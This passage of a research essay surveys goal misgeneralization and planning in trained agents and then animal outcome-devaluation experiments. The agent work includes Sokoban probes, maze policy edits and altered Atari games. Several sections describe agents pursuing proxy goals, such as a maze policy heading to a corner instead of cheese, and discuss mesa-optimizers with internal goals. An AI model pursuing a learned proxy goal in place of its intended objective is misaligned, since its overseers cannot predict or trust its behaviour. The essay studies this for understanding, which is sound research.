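Someone who ascribed to the agent the goal of covering segments would have predicted that it would carry on covering the rest. That prediction was wrong, as was the summary of its responses as "it avoids enemies and covers segments". A description of the network itself did better. Witty and colleagues measured how far the network's internal activity on each altered screen was from its activity on training screens, and found that performance was worst where the distance was greatest. They found this pattern after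 running the tests, but anyone could measure the distance before the agent makes a move and use it to predict that the agent will do badly, though not that it will stand still.

The network's estimates of future reward were consistently too high in the altered games, so they would have been misleading here, as the critic's were in CoinRun. More varied training helped most. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much in the altered games.

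### Detours in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a test with actual detours. They trained transformers, the kind of network that underlies language models, to predict the next turn in directions through Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks. Given new pairs of places, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time.

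The researchers then interfered as the networks generated routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. They made sure the network could always reach the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
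| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The fall from 99% to 66% suggests that the shortest-route network recovered from hardly any detours. Its training journeys averaged about 41 tokens, a few of which marked the start, destination and end, so a typical journey had around 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 68% of such journeys contain no detour (0.99^38 ≈ 0.68), so journeys without detours could account for nearly all of the 66%. This is a rough estimate, since journeys vary in length.

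An observer who had watched this network find the shortest route 97% of the time might well have ascribed to it the goal of reaching the destination, and so predicted that it would find a new route if it left the original one. Describing the network as giving the turns that usually come next on a shortest route would have led to a better prediction, because a network that does only this has no reliable response once it is off the route.

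Vafa and colleagues also had a way to anticipate the result without introducing detours. They took pairs of situations with different combinations of current place and destination, and checked whether each network allowed the right sequences of turns in one but not the other. The network trained on random walks picked out essentially all of the sequences that should distinguish the two situations, compared with 20% for the network trained on shortest routes and 24% for the one trained with altered street lengths. All three had done well on simpler checks, as nearly all of their next turns were legal. The stricter check correctly separated the robust network from the fragile ones, though three networks are a small sample.

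That check measures how well a network represents the map. A network that no longer represented its own position correctly would fail to reach the destination even if it had the goal of getting there, so the failures are weak evidence that it lacks that goal.

The random-walk network's success is not strong evidence for a goal either. Its training journeys already included turns away from the destination, so the detours resembled its training data, and a description of how its learned function extrapolates could predict that it would handle them. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games produced almost perfect games despite forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

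### Atari games made easier

When an agent fails in a changed environment, the change may have made the task too hard. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making Atari games easier, for example by having the cars in a road-crossing game stand still. They tested people as well as agents. About 130 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version.

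People's scores went up on 13 of the 15 altered games. They fell slightly on one and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze layout. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, but most of their scores fell sharply. The most robust deep learning agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse. IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average over a larger set of altered games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image handled colour changes well but still did poorly on most changes to how the game worked.

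In the table-tennis game Pong, describing the features an agent relies on predicted a failure that ascribing a goal to it would not. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the opponent's position is a good clue to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues' group had earlier found that agents relied on this clue. In one altered version of the game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that places its paddle according to the opponent's position should now miss, even though the ball is as easy to see as before. An agent with the goal of returning the ball should keep hitting it. Blüml and colleagues report that agents do play worse when the opponent is hidden or its behaviour is changed.

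*HackAtari* (2024), which introduced an earlier set of these altered games, treats relying on shortcuts in this way as goal misgeneralization. But a lower score alone doesn't show that an agent is still capably pursuing a different goal. Saying that the Pong agent has the goal of lining up with its opponent adds nothing to saying that it moves its paddle to where the opponent's position suggests the ball will be.

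Kangaroo, another of the games, may offer a better candidate for a proxy goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, and she also earns points for punching monkeys that attack her. Blüml and colleagues say that agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey. Their altered version removes the monkeys and their coconuts, so she can climb safely. An agent whose goal was to punch monkeys would have none to pursue, so its score there couldn't show whether it had that goal or had only learned responses to monkeys on the screen. A better test would keep the monkeys but place them where the kangaroo could reach them only by first moving away from them, and then record where she goes.

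## Do trained agents replan, and is there a goal inside the network?

When an agent fails in an altered game, its behaviour often can't show whether it lacked the goal or only the ability, so researchers can also look for a goal inside the network. Suppose some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, represent the agent's destination and are separate from whatever works out the route. If researchers overwrite those activations to represent another place, the agent should go there instead, from any starting point and around any walls it can normally handle.

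A list of habits gives no reason to expect this. The route memoriser in the seven-by-five room stores eight moves, so an experimenter would have to rewrite them one by one to send it to another corner. The planner stores its destination, and changing that one entry changes its moves in every room. Someone who knows about the entry can predict the effect of an edit that no one has tried.

### Planning without a built-in planner

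Much of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The usual version has four boxes and four targets in a playable area of eight by eight squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on this puzzle without giving them a model of the game or a procedure for trying out moves in advance. Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers run three times before each move. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, looking for agents that coped with a huge variety of situations, learned from few examples and made good use of extra time.

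After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while an earlier agent designed to simulate moves ahead solved 84%. The DRC had trained with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. The researchers also made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The whole board is visible from the start, so waiting reveals nothing new, but it improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. We would expect this improvement if the agent plans, but the description "it pushes boxes towards targets" gives no reason to expect it.

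Behaviour like this could also come from complicated heuristics that involve no planning, so later researchers examined what the network computes while it waits.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for plans in a DRC agent. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact off a network's activations. (Arghal and colleagues also probed their language model in gridworlds.) Bush and colleagues trained theirs to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each.

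A powerful probe might work out the plan from the board by itself, so the probes had only 160 parameters and received just the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. They did far better than probes that received the board instead. When their answers were drawn as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. While the agent had to wait, the arrows increasingly matched the moves it made later.

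The researchers then edited the plan to see whether the agent uses it. The probe has a list of 32 numbers for each answer, and adding that list to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing that answer there. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the list for "never" to squares along the short route and the list for a direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits with random numbers of similar size.

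| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only the start of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. A planner that treated the short route as closed would do the same. But the random edits also produced the long route more than a quarter of the time in five of the six comparisons, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network.

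Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test, using about 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the direction that the probe read changed the box's movement to match in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without leaving the box stuck.

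They also tried to edit something closer to a goal, the network's representation of which target comes next. This worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% on the more generous count. The probe for the next target was much less accurate than the one for box directions, so it may have missed the relevant activations. But on this evidence, researchers can change the network's route far more reliably than its choice of next target.

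### Does the network revise a blocked plan?

The agent sometimes revises its plan before it moves. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the decoded plan first had a box going down a short corridor, where the box would have kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. After a few more rounds of computation, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked.

In other levels, they made walls appear partway through and block the obvious route for a box. They present examples in which the network formed a workable new plan, and others in which a wall disappeared and it switched to a better route, but these examples don't show how often it succeeds. The test is close to what Tolman and Honzik did with their rats, but it is easier than it sounds because the agent sees the whole board at every step. A level with a new wall looks like any other level, and a network with no memory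 would treat it as one. The test does add evidence that the DRC replaces the plan already in its memory when the board changes.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw something similar when they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing. In most cases the network switched to a better plan and followed it. It looks as if the network kept the same end and changed its route, as in William James's account of Romeo. But they had edited the plan only at the current square and left the old plan in place on the others, so the network may have recovered the old plan rather than made a new one.

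Taufeeque and colleagues' best evidence for planning comes from levels where the agent starts by walking in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. They proposed that circling gives the network time to finish its plan. If so, the agent should circle less when it gets that time in another way, and forcing it to wait for six steps did remove about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced circles with waits of the same length, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

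The summary "It sometimes walks in circles early on" fits the original behaviour equally well but predicts neither result. Describing the agent as a planner predicted more because it included a claim about how the agent chooses its moves. That advantage would have been the same whatever outcome the agent was pursuing.

### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores its plan in particular channels, each a grid of activations with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these channels carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining channels.

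The network starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets. Fixed patterns of weights then extend these segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values in the channels, and the same weights carry these values back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps and lets another path replace it. Where two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

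The extension patterns encode where each move leads, so they amount to part of a model of the game, which the network learned without having one built in. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. In 2024, several of the same researchers found little sign that the network compares complete plans and picks the best, though they reported low confidence in this. Both findings may be right, because partial paths could compete within the network without it ever scoring whole plans.

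This mechanism predicts some behaviour that the training reward doesn't. Every step loses points, so an agent pursuing that reward should take the shorter of two paths. The DRC usually does, but its path channels don't record length, and it normally picks the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer path.

The mechanism also helps explain how far ahead the network can plan. In 2024 the researchers adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long but simple zigzag levels. It solved levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much thinking time it had. Neither ascribing the goal of finishing the level nor saying only that the network plans predicts a limit at that size. In the later study, the researchers made the extension patterns 1.4 times stronger so that longer paths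 would stay stable, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level.

A network that plans is still a function, and this account of its channels and weights describes how that function extrapolates. The account includes no goal, unless marking the targets and working back from them counts as having one. But someone who knows only that the network plans already has good reason to expect it to cope with extra boxes and new walls, and to do better if it waits before moving. They would need the detailed account to predict where it will fail.

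### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban's grid may suit this kind of network unusually well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong network that was not trained to demonstrate planning. They selected tactical puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. They replaced activations on individual squares and measured the effect on Leela's choice of next move. Replacing activations on the squares where later moves in the best line would land had an outsized effect. A network that evaluated only the immediate move would not be expected to depend on those squares.

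The researchers chose positions where look-ahead was likely, so their result doesn't show how often Leela relies on it. They also didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

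Even when the network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An observer who predicts Leela's moves from its ability to plan therefore also needs to know when those priors will override it.

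### Must a capable agent model its world?

The DRC learned part of a model of Sokoban, apparently because this helped it solve levels. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that some agents must contain a model of their environment. The theorem covers agents that receive a goal as an input and can pursue many different ones, such as steering the environment into a requested state. On a large set of these goals, the agent's performance must be within a fixed amount of the best possible. The agent must also observe the environment fully, and the next state must depend only on the present state and the agent's action. Under these conditions, anyone who can query the policy can recover a model of the environment from it. The better the agent performs and the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be.

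An agent's choices can reveal its model of the environment. Suppose each press of a lever opens a hatch with an unknown probability. We let an agent choose whether to aim for at most three openings in ten presses or more than three. A nearly ideal agent chooses whichever is more likely. If we repeat the question with other numbers in place of three, its choice will switch at some point. If it switches at about six, the agent must be treating the probability as roughly 0.6. A hundred presses would give a finer estimate.

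The theorem doesn't apply to the DRC, which has only one task, or to most of the agents that researchers have tested for goal misgeneralization. It also takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't show that an agent has a goal. The model it recovers may exist only implicitly in the agent's choices, with no separate part of the network that researchers could edit. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that are partly hidden from the agent and involve chance.

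Bellot and colleagues pointed out that knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict its behavior without knowing its beliefs. The theorem could help with this, since an observer could recover those beliefs from the choices of a sufficiently general agent. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the agent achieves its goals, not what the agent will assume after the environment shifts.

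### Cheese or corner

The Sokoban and chess studies examine agents pursuing the outcome their designers wanted. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals inside an agent that had misgeneralized. They studied one of the maze networks trained by Langosco and colleagues, which has 3.5 million parameters and controls a simulated mouse. In training, the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares of the maze, but in the new mazes it could be anywhere.

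The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The researchers ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept those with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, excluding mazes with the cheese in its old region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so an observer who ascribed to it only the goal of reaching the corner would usually have been wrong about where it went.

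They then used a statistical model to predict each choice from three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. They fitted the model to 80% of the mazes, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The model was right in 82.4% of the test mazes. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so the model made over a third fewer errors.

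The most interesting of these results is that the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the decision square in a straight line. If it wanted cheese and cared how long it took to get there, only the number of steps should matter, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. But leaving this distance out of the model lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and when they fitted the model to 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, the effect was zero or reversed in four of them. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters more. Without it the accuracy falls to 75.9%, and in all 13 networks the mouse was less drawn to cheese further from the corner.

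The model combines both kinds of description, since it treats the distances as features and the response to them as a choice between two destinations. Once an observer has predicted the destination, the maze determines the whole route. A feature rule without destinations would have to predict each turn separately.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues visually inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and they found 11 with high activations where the cheese was.

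To check what these channels carry, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels mainly carry the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information that affects the mouse's moves.

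For the next, much smaller edit, the researchers chose a location in one channel and set the activation there, one of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It still found its way around the walls, though no one had trained it to respond to such an edit.

But the edit only partly controlled where the mouse went. The researchers removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated the mouse's average probability per step of heading straight for the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. These averages mix easy targets with hard ones. The edit worked less well the further a target was from the path to the top-right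 corner, so the mouse was still drawn to the corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

The 11 channels may be part of a circuit for the goal of reaching the cheese, as Mini and colleagues describe them, but they could equally well serve as the mouse's eyesight. If they register where the cheese is, editing them would be like showing the mouse cheese that isn't there. That would redirect the mouse whether it wants cheese or merely responds to the sight of it, so redirecting it this way doesn't establish that the network has a goal.

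Another of their experiments favours this reading. They calculated how the network's activations in a maze differ with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference instead did not make it more likely to go there. They made a similar edit for the corner. Adding that difference made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. If the network had a single setting for how strongly it pursues each outcome, we would expect both edits to work in both directions.

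### One goal or several?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. A single goal that includes a trade-off might also explain its behavior. The researchers considered a mouse that gains value at every step from being close to the corner, gains extra value from sharing a square with the cheese, and gives less weight to later gains. This mouse doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. It would go for cheese that is only a few steps away or close to the corner, and otherwise head for the corner. This fits the two more reliable effects of distance. It doesn't obviously explain why straight-line distance from the decision square would matter, but the evidence for that effect is weak.

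The researchers doubted that a function of this kind would be accurate in detail, but they hadn't yet tested one. If a mouse set off towards the cheese and then turned back with nothing new in view, that would be evidence against such a function, because the same fixed values would send the mouse towards the cheese again when it got back to the decision square. A mouse with several competing tendencies could turn back if their strengths changed as it moved. The researchers weakly suspected that the network was inconsistent in this way.

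Alexander Turner, who supervised the study, has said that before seeing the results he predicted roughly that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes the top-right region, and would search for cheese more strongly once it was in that region. He reasoned that training had reinforced cheese-seeking most strongly there. The forecast was broadly correct, and it is a rare case of someone predicting misgeneralization from how an agent was trained. But it was informal and gave no probabilities, so no one can score it against a rival forecast. Langosco and colleagues had already published their finding that mice trained in this way run to the corner, so that part of the forecast may not have been difficult.

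Turner contrasts his forecast with the assumption that training produces a goal chosen at random from all those that fit the training rewards. Outside the training mazes, such a goal could favor any behavior, including going to the bottom-left square, so the assumption assigns almost no probability to what the mouse did. People who disagreed with him replied that the motivations he describes are goals that fit training. They may be right, but then the prediction depends mainly on the account of which goals training reinforces, and saying that the agent will have a goal adds little.

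All of these edits changed where the mouse went, but none clearly changed how much it valued the cheese. An experimenter would need outcome devaluation to distinguish wanting the cheese from responding to the sight of it.

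## What do outcome devaluation tests show about animals?

Psychologists have run outcome devaluation tests on rats since the 1970s. An animal that was acting to get a reward should act less once experimenters make the reward worthless. An animal acting out of habit should carry on as before, because the situation triggers its response regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

The test bears on an old dispute about what animals learn from rewards. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which he stated in 1911, held that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this view, a rat that presses a lever for food has learned to press when the lever is there, and it need not know that pressing brings food. Edward Tolman thought that the rat expects the food. Both views explain why a hungry rat presses more if pressing earns food. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural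 and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, psychologists made little progress on the question for most of the twentieth century because they had no behavioural technique for testing the theories. (Tolman and Honzik's blocked path was one attempt, but its interpretation was disputed from the start.)

### One pellet earned, one pellet free

Adams and Dickinson reported the classic experiment in "Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation" (1981). As Perez and Dickinson describe it in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (2019), hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind regardless of what they did. The rats earned the first 50 pellets with one press each, and the next 50 with an average of nine presses each.

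The experimenters then took the lever away. They let each rat eat one kind of pellet and then made the rat ill, until it refused that kind when offered it. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the free one. The experimenters then put the lever back and counted presses, which no longer produced anything. Rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellet pressed less than rats that had learned to refuse the free one.

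The groups differed only in whether pressing had produced the pellet they now refused. Every rat had been ill and had come to refuse one kind of pellet, so sickness or a general loss of appetite can't explain why the groups behaved differently. Rats in both groups had also received both kinds of pellet during training, so rats in either group could have disliked the box because it reminded them of bad food.

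Taking the lever away kept the rats from associating pressing with illness. If they had pressed, eaten and then felt sick, the sickness could have weakened the response directly, even in a rat that didn't know what pressing produced. The experimenters also had to check that the rats refused the pellet, because if the rats still liked it, continued pressing would not be evidence of a habit.

The most important precaution was to deliver no food in the final test. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may receive a pellet that now disgusts it. The disgust punishes the press, so the rat then presses less, just as it would if it had been pressing to get the pellet. In an experiment Adams published in 1980, rats with an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had earned pressed as much as rats without the aversion while no pellets came, but less once pressing produced pellets again. If he had run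 only the test with pellets, he might have concluded that these rats had been pressing to get them.

Because the test delivers no pellets, a rat has to rely on what it already knows. It has learned that pressing the lever produces a certain pellet, and later, with no lever present, that this pellet makes it ill. It has never pressed the lever and got something disgusting, so to press less it has to combine the two lessons. Ascribing to the rat the goal of getting the pellet predicts that it will press less than rats that haven't learned that the pellet makes them ill, while the description "it presses when the lever is there" predicts no difference between the groups.

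Robert Rescorla later made the comparison within each animal. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which his rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for a sugar solution. Rescorla paired one of these foods with illness, then let the rats choose between the lever and the chain with no food available. They did less of whichever action had produced the devalued food. Each rat's hunger, illness and box were the same for both actions, so the result depended on which action had produced which food. A description of how readily the rat acts in that box can't predict which action it will do less.

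### When more training removes the effect

In "Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation" (1982), Adams examined whether long practice turns rats' lever pressing into a habit. He rewarded every press with a pellet, and stopped after 100 rewards for some rats and 500 for others. In a later test without pellets, rats trained with 100 rewards pressed less if they had an aversion to the pellets. Rats trained with 500 rewards pressed about the same amount whether or not they had the aversion. When pressing produced pellets again, all the rats with an aversion pressed less than the others. The rats trained with 500 rewards had therefore learned to dislike the pellets too, but this had not reduced their pressing in the earlier test.

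When each press earns one reward, rats that earn 500 rewards also make five times as many presses as rats that earn 100, so Adams varied the number of presses, the number of rewards and the spacing of sessions separately. The table summarizes his results as Nelson reports them.

| Training | Pressed less after devaluation? |
|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one per press | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one per press | No |
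| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |
| 100 rewards, the last 50 at one per ten presses | Yes |
| 500 rewards, the last 450 at one per ten presses | No |
| 100 rewards, plus nine sessions of free pellets with no lever | No |

The rats that pressed 500 times in two days still pressed less after devaluation, so pressing a lot is not enough to form a habit. The rats in the last row had earned no more pellets than those two rows above, but eating many free pellets made their pressing insensitive to the pellets' value. Someone who predicted habits from the amount of practice alone would have been wrong about both groups.

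The effect of devaluation also depends on how pressing is related to reward. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. If one press in ten produces a pellet, a rat that goes from 30 presses a minute to 60 will go from 3 pellets a minute to 6. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If food becomes available about once a minute, the rat gets about one pellet a minute at either speed. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams trained rats on both kinds of schedule, matching some groups for the chance that a press would produce food and others for how often food arrived. Devaluation reduced pressing only after ratio training. Perez and Dickinson note that earlier studies of lever pressing, which had used interval schedules, all failed to find an effect of devaluation.

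To explain these results, Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal tracks how closely its rate of acting has correlated with its rate of reward over the last few minutes. The stronger the correlation, the more the action depends on its outcome. A separate habit system strengthens any response that reward closely follows, and the two systems' contributions add up. A rat that has settled into a steady rate of pressing has little variation from which to detect a correlation, so habit takes over. The theory was built to fit known results, and reproducing them in simulations is weaker support than predicting new ones. But Nelson's experiments agree with its general idea. Rats pressed out of habit once their pressing had become steady, and changing the schedule or the size of the reward could make even highly trained rats sensitive to devaluation.

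Long training doesn't always produce a habit. Colwill and Rescorla (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, trained each rat to perform two actions for the same food, one for much longer than the other, and to poke its nose into a hole for a different food. The extra training didn't change how sensitive the action was to devaluation of the food. Dickinson and others have argued that an animal with several actions and foods continues to experience the connection between what it does and what it gets.

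A later experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson supports this explanation. They trained rats on interval schedules. Some had two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar solution, and others had a single lever for one food and received the other free. The rats trained on two levers pressed less for the devalued food, even when the test offered them only one lever, but the rats trained on a single lever did not.

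Brain studies suggest that a rat that presses out of habit may still know what pressing produces. Coutureau and Killcross trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their pressing, then temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, which made the rats sensitive to devaluation again. Nelson concludes that training suppresses knowledge of the outcome instead of erasing it. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, also kept long-trained rats sensitive, while damage to a neighbouring part made rats insensitive. In *Navigation through the complex world*, Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) compare goal-directed control to model-based reinforcement learning, which works out the consequences of actions, and habitual control to model-free learning, which relies on values stored from past rewards.

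### A belief and a desire

Dickinson and Balleine proposed in 1994 that an action is goal-directed if it depends on both a belief that the action causes the outcome and a current desire for that outcome. Devaluation removes the desire but leaves the belief in place. A companion test breaks the link between action and outcome while the animal still wants the outcome.

In one version, Balleine and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever that had a 5% chance of producing food on each press. They then also gave the rats free food, with a 5% chance in every second without a press, so that pressing no longer made food more likely. Free food might reduce pressing just because eating takes time, so they gave some rats the same food they earned by pressing and others a different one. Rats given the same food pressed less than those given a different one. Eating took time in both groups, but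 only rats given a different food could still influence which food they got by pressing.

In a harsher version, the omission test, pressing prevents or delays a reward. Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each. The researchers then delivered free sugar solution every 30 seconds on average, but a press on one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The rats with less training pressed the delaying lever less than the other, while those with more training didn't distinguish between them.

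This agrees with the devaluation results, but the omission test is harder to interpret because the rats have to learn something new during it. A rat that wanted the sugar might take a long time to notice that pressing now delays it, especially after hundreds of rewarded presses. Until then, it would keep pressing because it still wanted the sugar and believed that pressing helped. An omission test alone can't distinguish this rat from one that presses out of habit.

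### The rat may not know that the food has changed

The devaluation test has a similar problem. In experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and became ill straight afterwards. In the test the next day, only rats that had tasted the solution again since their illness pressed less. The others may have acquired an aversion without yet discovering it. Balleine and Dickinson called this process of discovery "incentive learning".

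Changes in hunger have a similar effect. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for food pellets, then fed them to reduce their hunger. This did not detectably change how much they pressed in the test unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. An observer who assumed that the well-fed rats knew the pellets had become less attractive would have wrongly concluded that they were pressing out of habit, when they had not yet learned of the change.

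Rescorla's rats, however, performed the relevant action less after a single illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the actions were not equally close to the food. Their own rats had pressed the lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the food, while Rescorla's could reach it without opening a panel.

They tested this idea on 16 thirsty rats, which had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. They injected eight rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately after a session, and the other eight six hours later, when the illness would have little effect on the value of the sugar. During the session, the two groups had performed the actions at similar rates (5.8 and 5.5 times a minute for the first action, 6.9 and 6.5 for the second). In a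 test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first just as often.

A further experiment let some rats taste the sugar again after the illness and gave others only water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action but not the second. In the first experiment, when the actions produced sugar again, both declined in the group injected immediately.

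Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depended on the value the rat had experienced for itself, while the second was influenced by Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal responds to a cue because of what the cue has signalled. So a rat may fail a devaluation test because it doesn't know that the outcome has lost its value, and may pass one without using a belief about what its action causes. To interpret a result, the experimenter needs separate evidence of what the animal knows, and should test an action some distance from the food.

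### Overtraining people

A study by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to extend Adams's result to people. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

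de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. Two of the experiments used Tricomi's own task. Two others trained people to avoid a shock or a loud noise, and one used a task designed to catch people responding for outcomes that were no longer worth anything. Based on Tricomi's result, eight people per group should have been enough, but de Wit and colleagues used at least 24. That gave them about an 80% chance of detecting an effect roughly half the size.

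In one avoidance experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students that it was safe, and tested whether they still pressed that pedal, giving no shocks whether they pressed or not. Students who had practised more were no more likely to press the useless pedal. But 33 repetitions is little practice compared with a rat's hundreds of presses, and telling people that an outcome has changed may make them think about their actions. These objections apply less to the two attempts to repeat Tricomi's study.

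*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* lists further failures to repeat Tricomi's result, by Gera and colleagues and, in a later multi-laboratory study, by Pool and colleagues. Its own experiment used a phone game that people could play in everyday life. Longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who trained more and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, which is hard to explain if repetition alone creates habits.

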